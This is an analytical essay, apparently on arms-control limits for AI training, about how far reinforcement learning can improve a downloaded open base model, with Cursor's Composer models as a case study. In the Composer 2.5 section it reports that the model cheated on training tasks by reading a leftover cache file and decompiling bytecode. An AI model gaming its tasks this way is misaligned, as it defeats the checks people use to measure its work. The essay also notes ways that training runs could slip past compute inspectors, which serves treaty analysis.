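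If FLOP is the legal measure, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP probably permits R1-Zero, the best-known demonstration of what RL can do. An inspector who could read the training logs would find that DeepSeek used less than a third of that amount, so a state could repeat the run several times within the limit. An inspector who instead multiplied chips by hours and assumed normal efficiency would conclude that the run broke the limit.

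The run would break Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule if it took place outside a monitored site, but it would be fairly easy to hide because it needs only 512 chips for eight days. Smaller models need even less hardware. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 205,000 attempts. If every attempt had reached the maximum of 160,000 tokens, the RL would have taken about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (excluding attention), less than 1% of the limit.

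R1-Zero's run cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 cost $294,000 in all, on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. These figures exclude staff and trial runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, explains that its developers had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four settings at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. A state new to RL would probably waste more than DeepSeek did.

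### The comparison between GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's models seem to show the same effect as DeepSeek's. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. They scored 50% and 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The joint post estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

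Both that estimate and the link between the two models are inferences. If o1 started from a stronger base model, RL would account for less of the improvement.

Like R1-Zero, o1 writes much more before it answers. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale*, argues that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example, and that a smaller part remains when the length is held fixed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended reasoning. RL still deserves credit for the gain from longer reasoning, since the base model could not make good use of so much text before. But in addition to the cost of training, a state would pay for the longer answers every time it used the model.

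### From one per cent to parity

RL added little to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Ord puts the total at about 1.01 times the cost of training the base model alone. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI calculated that RL took under 0.01% of pretraining compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Both models had first been trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so they were already advanced when RL began. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

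Companies then quickly increased the compute they used for RL. OpenAI reported ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier, and Epoch AI is almost certain that this refers to the reasoning stage. In July 2025 xAI said that Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). A chart in xAI's launch video showed RL and pretraining compute at about the same level.

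That chart is the best evidence that any company has used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it comes from xAI's own publicity. If xAI was measuring chip-time, RL's share of the FLOP would be smaller, since chips do less arithmetic per hour during RL. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached parity but were not far off.

Open developers' technical reports show longer RL stages but seldom give RL's share of training compute. *Olmo 3*, from December 2025, states that pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported thousands of further RL steps for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to the comparison in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. DeepSeek had also continued pretraining on 944 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on that much text takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice MIRI's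 post-training limit, before any RL begins.

RL on a model this large can also be slow. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports tests in which a single RL step on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes on 512 Huawei Ascend chips. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 427,000 chip-hours, four times what R1-Zero used in 10,400 steps. The two cases involved different chips and probably differed in the number and length of attempts, so the step count in a technical report is a poor guide to compute.

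Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. If half of that went to RL, xAI used about 1,200 times as many chip-hours on RL as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Even if the chips ran at 5% of their peak speed, the RL would have taken around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 200 times what MIRI's draft would allow a state to add to an existing model. A capped state could therefore run RL on the scale of early 2025, applied to a much better base, but not on the scale xAI reached a few months later.

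## How far reinforcement learning can take a fixed base

If a treaty did not limit post-training, a capped state could apply as much RL to a downloaded model as Grok 4 received, or more. Its gains would depend on how quickly the returns to RL fall and on whether the base model sets a ceiling that more RL cannot raise. There is little evidence on returns. There is more on the ceiling, and differences in how hard the test problems were for the base model explain much of the apparent contradiction in that evidence.

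### Ord's exchange rates

In October 2025 Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimated the returns from a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition. One plots it against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Each compute axis is logarithmic and covers a hundredfold range, and the points lie close to a straight line:

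100 times more inference: accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%

100 times more RL: accuracy rises from about 33% to 66%

Each tenfold increase in inference therefore adds 30 percentage points, while each tenfold increase in RL adds about 16. Because the RL slope is about half as steep, multiplying inference by k has about the same effect as multiplying RL by k². Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference or, by this rule, 10,000 times more RL. The rule is rough, and calculating directly from the RL slope of 33 points per hundredfold increase gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

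Ord then looked for the same pattern in later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, which fits the rule well. OpenAI used ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach a given score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weak evidence for the rule because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, and Ord infers a tenfold increase partly from the pattern itself.

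He then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. According to two earlier estimates, one based on programs that play board games, a hundredfold increase in training helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. By the k² rule, RL would have to increase a millionfold to match that increase in inference, and therefore to match one step between GPT models.

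Ord attributes RL's early success, despite its inefficiency, to companies starting from almost no RL compute. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres of 200,000 chips each. In a revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed that another 10- or 100-fold increase might still be affordable.

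A state under the cap would start at the low-compute end of this curve. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP allows about three to ten times as much RL as R1-Zero probably used. On Ord's slope, that increase would add 8 to 16 points on a test like AIME, about the same gain as giving the model two to three times as much inference compute.

### One bit per attempt

Ord offers a reason for the poor returns in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, the model learns the right answer for every token it predicts. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and once the model has become good at prediction, perhaps 3 of those bits are still news to it. RL with right-or-wrong scoring gives the model only one verdict for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds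 with probability p, the verdict carries this much information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail score gives the model at most 1 bit of information per attempt when it succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens before anyone scores its work gets about 3 million times less per token than in pretraining.

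If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided one bit of feedback, the total was less than a megabyte. V3's pretraining provided around 4 × 10^13 bits, or about 5 terabytes, if each of its roughly 14 trillion tokens carried 3 bits. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came from less than a megabyte of feedback, which is far too little to hold a new body of knowledge but seems to be enough to identify which of the model's existing methods work.

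Ord accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, such as the wording of a hasty online comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters to the person who set it. Scoring partial success could also provide more than one bit. He expects the shortage of information to limit the breadth of RL's gains. Pretraining on all kinds of text improved skills that developers hadn't targeted, while RL mostly improves the ones they choose to train. When DeepMind used RL to train agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

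One reader pointed out a gap in this explanation in the comments on Ord's essay. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every level of performance, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways without getting flatter. The curve gets flatter only if the information gained per FLOP shrinks as training goes on. That may well happen, since attempts tend to get longer during RL, but it probably explains only part of the difference.

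### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. It gives less weight to his figure of 10,000, which depends on slopes read from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Ord's revised paper weakens the objection about the axes by reproducing another copy of the o1 charts, which shows relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. But the data are still scarce, and nearly all of them come from one company and one mathematics competition.

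Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope can change. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny share of training costs, and developers have since improved both their algorithms and their training tasks. In one published comparison, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope reduces the compute multiple needed for a given gain to its square root. If RL improved accuracy as steeply as inference does, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute would become 100-fold, and his million-fold increase would become a thousand-fold.

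Epoch AI notes that RL also lets models complete long tasks that they could not have completed before with any amount of inference, so there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks. A commenter on Ord's essay similarly argued that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 even when both use a great deal of inference. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and his claim about the cost of that reasoning doesn't imply that RL is dispensable. Epoch AI expects that cost to shrink as the price of a given level of ability falls.

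### A measured curve with a ceiling

The newer recipe comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how RL improves with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, tested the model on these every hundred steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that were correct:

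R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the model's accuracy at the start, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy climbs. B was about 2 for the final recipe, which means the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, after which further RL on the same problems barely improves accuracy.

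Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the model's later performance stayed close to the curve's forecast. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, which means that at most about 65% of attempts would be correct however long the run went on. DeepSeek also used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, but on older chips and on a model with more than four times as many active parameters.

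Some design choices raised the ceiling, and others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Larger batches, longer attempts and some changes to the training formula also raised it. The method of normalising the advantages made little difference. It is hard to attribute the gains to any one choice, though, because removing the choices one at a time from the final recipe barely changed the ceiling.

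The precision result complicates a cap on FLOP because a state could get a substantially better model from the same amount of RL by fixing a numerical problem, which would add very little to its FLOP count. A state with a poor RL recipe could also see performance plateau at a low level and wrongly conclude that RL could not improve its base model any further.

The ceiling is also specific to the set of problems and the length allowed for each attempt. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on problems like the ones they trained on. Raising the limit on an attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A developer who adds harder tasks and allows longer attempts as the model improves may be able to move to a new S-curve with a higher ceiling. This could be why the accuracy of OpenAI's models kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, when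 a single S-curve with B = 2 would have levelled off much sooner.

### Whether the base could already do it

A model that gets 10% of its attempts right may be failing on 90% of the problems, or it may be able to solve most of them once in a while. Researchers tell these cases apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate for that problem is:

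pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A test's score is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RL in this way on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were mostly from the Qwen family. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained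 version with 128 attempts.

One of their runs, which used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, shows the trade developing. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An example with two problems shows how both columns can be true. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 1%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and, in doing so, lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at the harder problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once, while the RL-trained model has no chance.

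Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code must pass a set of tests. On AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems.

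Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions that were already within its reach. This limit is not inherent to RL, since programs trained with it have surpassed every human player of Go. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because there are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on its pretraining to produce anything sensible, so it rarely strays far enough to find something new.

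Even if they are right, a state would still have good reason to use RL. The base model's 69% is useful only to someone who can run 256 attempts and recognise the correct one. For most work, a model that succeeds on the first attempt 28% of the time is far better than one that does so 10% of the time. The training run above was also short, with about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

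### Cases in which RL went further

ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues describe, is evidence that longer training helps. The project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It reported solutions that the base model had not found, and scores that rivalled larger models' on some tests. Cursor also reported better best-of-k results after RL for Composer 2.

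Nobody outside the developer knows what text models like these were pretrained on, so a skill that seems new may be one the model already had but rarely showed. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this doubt by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

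On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, RL did raise pass@128, by up to 42%, so the models had learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains than any in their pretraining data. The best training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, where the base model still succeeded occasionally. The gains shrank or vanished when the training problems were already easy, or so hard that the base model almost never solved them. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

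In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in much larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, most clearly in mathematics. But on the BoxNet puzzle, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, even though the training data contained no such puzzles. On one set of programming problems, adding 5,000 coding tasks to Qwen's training data reversed the direction in which its coverage changed.

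They also compared the strategies behind the answers to 240 questions. The RL-trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for its base. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one case, the base always compared every pair of positions in a text, while the trained model usually did a faster binary search.

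Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 attempts will use it. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model picks each of its existing strategies. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 10%. If RL makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, pass@1024 rises to 64%, and a researcher who stopped at 1,024 attempts could easily mistake this for a new ability.

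The distinction matters less to a state under a training cap than to a scientist, because a skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is no use to anyone until RL makes it common. The state needs to know how rare a skill can be before RL fails to find it, and the studies largely agree on this. They find that RL extends a model's abilities a short way past what it already does reliably, provided that the trainer keeps supplying tasks the model sometimes solves. A sequence of such tasks could take the model a long way in small steps, but none of these experiments shows how far.

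### What RL adds poorly

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts, because a model can rarely reason its way to a fact it has never read. If a model of V3's size had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a figure correctly in a 100-token answer, it would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP of RL before it could expect its first success. Reading the figure in a 50-token passage takes about 10^13 FLOP. The model may need many readings to remember it, but even a thousand would take 3,000 times less compute than guessing.

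Languages present the same difficulty, because a model that cannot write a sensible sentence in a language produces no good attempts for RL to reinforce. Specialist fields are probably an intermediate case. A model can sometimes reason from general knowledge, but it still needs the field's vocabulary and basic methods.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this by varying how often their models met a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, during pretraining. The models saw only the simplest two-operation problems in the new setting. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the models' skills over to the new setting, even though half of the RL problems came from it. At 1%, RL worked well, even on problems of 20 operations. The study didn't test large models or real languages or sciences, and the threshold may be quite different for them. But the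 result suggests that a little exposure during pretraining can determine whether RL works at all.

Developers supply that exposure by continuing pretraining on new text. Many now include this stage, often called mid-training, between general pretraining and RL. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems.

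A state limited to 10^23 FLOP of post-training could train a model of Kimi K2.5's size on about 520 billion tokens of new text, which is probably more than exists in most specialist fields, but this would leave no compute for RL. Splitting the allowance would make more sense, with enough text to give the model some initial ability in the field and RL to improve it.

Both methods can damage skills the state wants to keep. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics RL raised some scores outside mathematics and lowered others, and that identical training often changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions. Gemma got worse in every other domain after supervised fine-tuning on a Qwen model's solutions. A state would therefore have to test its own model on a wide range of skills, because another developer's results with a different base would not reliably predict its own.

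### A 10^24 base with unlimited RL against a 10^26 base

No published experiment settles how much RL can make up for a weaker base. Such an experiment would need two base models, one pretrained with a hundred times the compute of the other, and enough RL on the weaker one that more would no longer improve it. Khatri and colleagues leave the relation between RL and pretraining compute to future work.

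Whether RL could feasibly make up for a hundredfold difference in pretraining depends on the disputed slope. That difference is one GPT-sized step, so by Ord's exchange rates the smaller model would need a million times more RL. Starting from R1-Zero's 1 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, it would need at least 10^28, a hundred times the compute needed to pretrain the larger base. If better algorithms have doubled the slope, a thousandfold increase would be enough. The total would then be 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what xAI may already have used on RL for Grok 4.

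This calculation assumes that returns never run out, but Khatri and colleagues' curves level off for any fixed set of tasks. They also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much RL compute, and its projected ceiling was much higher. The two models differ in design and data as well as size, so the result doesn't give an exchange rate between model size and RL compute, but it suggests that a stronger base gains more from each unit of RL compute.

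The evidence for the smaller model is stronger if the larger one gets no RL. OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, then retired GPT-4.5, while reasoning models became the company's main line. On mathematics and programming, a 10^24 FLOP base model with plenty of RL might well beat a 10^26 FLOP model with only pretraining. But this comparison would seldom arise in practice, because a developer who could afford the larger base would apply RL to it too.

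The smaller model would also be least likely to catch up in subjects where nobody had built training tasks. RL might bring it level in the skills a state chose to train but leave it well behind on obscure facts, minor languages and unfamiliar kinds of work. Training on more text or learning from a better teacher model would help more than RL in those areas. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly outperformed its base model however many attempts each was allowed.

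## Documented cases of further training on another developer's weights

Some companies have trained another developer's open weights much further and published the results. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has given one of the fullest accounts. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a programming model, without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi under an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

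### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Before choosing a base model, Cursor tested three open models: Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor measured what each model knew about programming, how well it could reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi scored highest on knowledge (83%, against 69% for DeepSeek), but DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor picked Kimi, which has 1.04 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored how well the models already worked as coding agents, because RL changes that ability so much that the starting score is a poor guide to the finished model.

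Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on text that was mostly code. It spent most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether extra pretraining helps RL, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three versions of the model different amounts of extra pretraining, then applied the same RL to each. The versions that predicted code better before RL also earned higher rewards after it. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that extra pretraining followed by RL beat RL alone in their tiny models.

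In the RL stage, the model worked on programming tasks, each in its own virtual machine. It could read and edit files, run commands, and search the project and the web through the same harness that Cursor's customers use. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well written, with penalties for habits that annoy users, such as leaving to-do lists unfinished.

The algorithm was close to GRPO, but Cursor did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is equally correct, the scores differ only because of minor qualities such as style. The standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it would give those qualities as much weight as correctness.

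A single attempt by a coding agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. To keep chips from sitting idle while the longest attempts finished, Cursor trained asynchronously, generating attempts on some chips while updating the model on others. The generating chips loaded new weights as soon as they arrived, even partway through an attempt, so the model learned from attempts by recent versions of itself.

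After each training step, Cursor sent the generating clusters only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Those clusters could therefore be in the United States and Europe, with no direct link to the training cluster. An inspector who monitored only the training cluster would have missed much of the run.

### What the training added

Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base and with other models on three benchmarks. CursorBench is a private set of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. Its requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public SWE-bench test. For the public benchmarks, the table lists Cursor's figures first and the developers' own figures second.

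| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 / 73.3 | 59.6 / 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 / none given | 66.5 / 75.1 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi, and passed Opus 4.6. The training closed about 90% of the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.4. The gain looks much smaller on public tests, based on the developers' own figures. Composer 2 closed about 45% of the gap to GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, and on SWE-bench Multilingual it scored less than a point above what Moonshot had reported for Kimi.

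Part of the difference probably comes from the harness. Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness throughout RL, while its tools were unfamiliar to Kimi. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi scored 8 points lower in Cursor's test than in Moonshot's, while Opus 4.6 lost only 2. If Kimi also lost 8 points on CursorBench, familiarity with the harness would account for about a third of the 25-point gain. Developers also have an incentive to choose settings that suit their own models, so Moonshot's figures may be slightly high.

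Cursor also tracked the model's scores on held-out tasks during RL. The average and best-of-k scores both rose, so there was no sign of the trade-off that Yue and colleagues had found. Rush suggests in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. However, RL may only have made rare solutions more common.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. It started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, although Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 in April. A developer that switches bases can keep its tasks and software but has to repeat the training, because changes to one model's weights don't transfer to another's. A capped state would have to repeat it each time it switched to a newer model.

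Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes to the method. One addresses the problem that a single score for a long attempt gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, for example, Cursor inserts a list of the real tools at that point. The list raises the probability that the model gives to a valid tool, and training then moves the model's probabilities without the list towards these better ones. The model in effect teaches itself, and it learns far more than the one bit per attempt in Ord's calculation.

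The other change was a larger supply of hard tasks. The model had begun to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. For one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working project with a large set of tests. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. Anyone with well-tested public code could produce tasks this way. But the model also learned to cheat. In one case it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface.

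Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists scores of 67 for Claude Opus 4.7, 65 for GPT-5.5 and 63 for Composer, each in its own developer's harness. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), gives Composer and Opus one point less each. It also puts the cost per task at $0.07 for the standard version of Composer, compared with $4.10 for Opus and $4.82 for GPT-5.5.

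These results are the best independent evidence that a developer can bring an open base model close to the leading closed models in one field. However, nearly 90% of the index gain over Composer 2, which had scored 48, came from one of the index's three tests. Composer 2.5 rose from 12% to 47% on a hard version of SWE-bench Pro, but gained only 2 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 on a test of questions about code. Cursor itself measured a larger gain on Terminal-Bench, from 61.7% to 69.3%.

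Even on Cursor's figures, Composer did not catch up with OpenAI's models on that benchmark. Composer 2 was 13.4 points behind the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and Composer 2.5 was 13.4 points behind GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5 and slightly below Opus 4.7.

### How much compute Cursor added

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own additional training at 85% of the total, which leaves 15% for the base. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so:

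Composer 2: 5.8 × 10^24 / 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 in total, of which Cursor added 1.7 × 10^25

Composer 2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 / 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 in total, of which Cursor added 3.3 × 10^25

On this reading, Composer 2 took slightly more compute than the original GPT-4, counting the training of its base model, and Cursor supplied most of it. Downloading the base model saved Cursor a quarter of the total compute for Composer 2 and less than a sixth for Composer 2.5. At MIRI's price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's share would have cost around $17 million for Composer 2 and $33 million for Composer 2.5, or several times more if the chips ran as inefficiently as they often do in RL.

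The calculation rests on uncertain assumptions. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Kimi K2.5 only "likely", and "about a quarter" is a round number. It is also unclear what Cursor counted as the base. Moonshot made K2.5 by further training the older Kimi K2 base, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. If Cursor counted only the original pretraining of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its own share would be about half as large.

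More importantly, Cursor may have measured "compute" in chip-hours or spending rather than FLOP. R1-Zero's chips probably ran at a tenth to a fifth of their pretraining efficiency. If Cursor's did too, and most of its chip-time went to RL, the FLOP totals would be far lower.

| Assumption | Added for Composer 2 (FLOP) | Added for Composer 2.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute means FLOP, and the base is Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
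| Compute means FLOP, and the base is Kimi K2 only | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Compute means chip-time, mostly spent on inefficient RL | 2 to 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 to 7 × 10^24 |

There is an argument for each reading. Outsiders can work out a model's training FLOP from its published size and token count, but they can't easily learn how many chip-hours the training took, so FLOP would have been the natural unit for comparing Cursor's training with Moonshot's.

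At 8 operations per active parameter per token, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 70 trillion tokens of RL, or 700 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Attention takes up much of the compute at that length, which might reduce the number to around 200 million, but R1-Zero needed only about 5 million. Cursor also says it never trained on the same task twice, so it would have needed millions of different tasks. Continued pretraining must account for some of the total, but 10 trillion tokens of it would use only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor could run hundreds of thousands of environments at once, so RL on this scale isn't impossible, but the figure of 10^25 seems more likely to be too high than too low.

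Across this range of estimates, Cursor used far more compute than MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. If the lowest estimate for Composer 2 is right and Epoch AI's figure for the base model is also three times too high, Cursor still added about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. If the highest estimate is right, the limit would allow less than 1% of the compute Cursor added. Composer's results therefore show what a state could achieve if a treaty left post-training uncapped, but they are little evidence of what it could achieve within a tight limit.

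Between the two models, Cursor's contribution of compute roughly doubled, if both percentages use the same measure, and the score on a harder version of CursorBench rose from 52.2% to 63.2%. Cursor also changed its tasks and training methods at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to compute.

### Whether a state could repeat it

Cursor has published Composer's results only for programming, a field that suits RL unusually well. The most favourable results come from CursorBench, which Cursor wrote and ran on its own product. The Artificial Analysis results are more convincing, but they also cover only programming.

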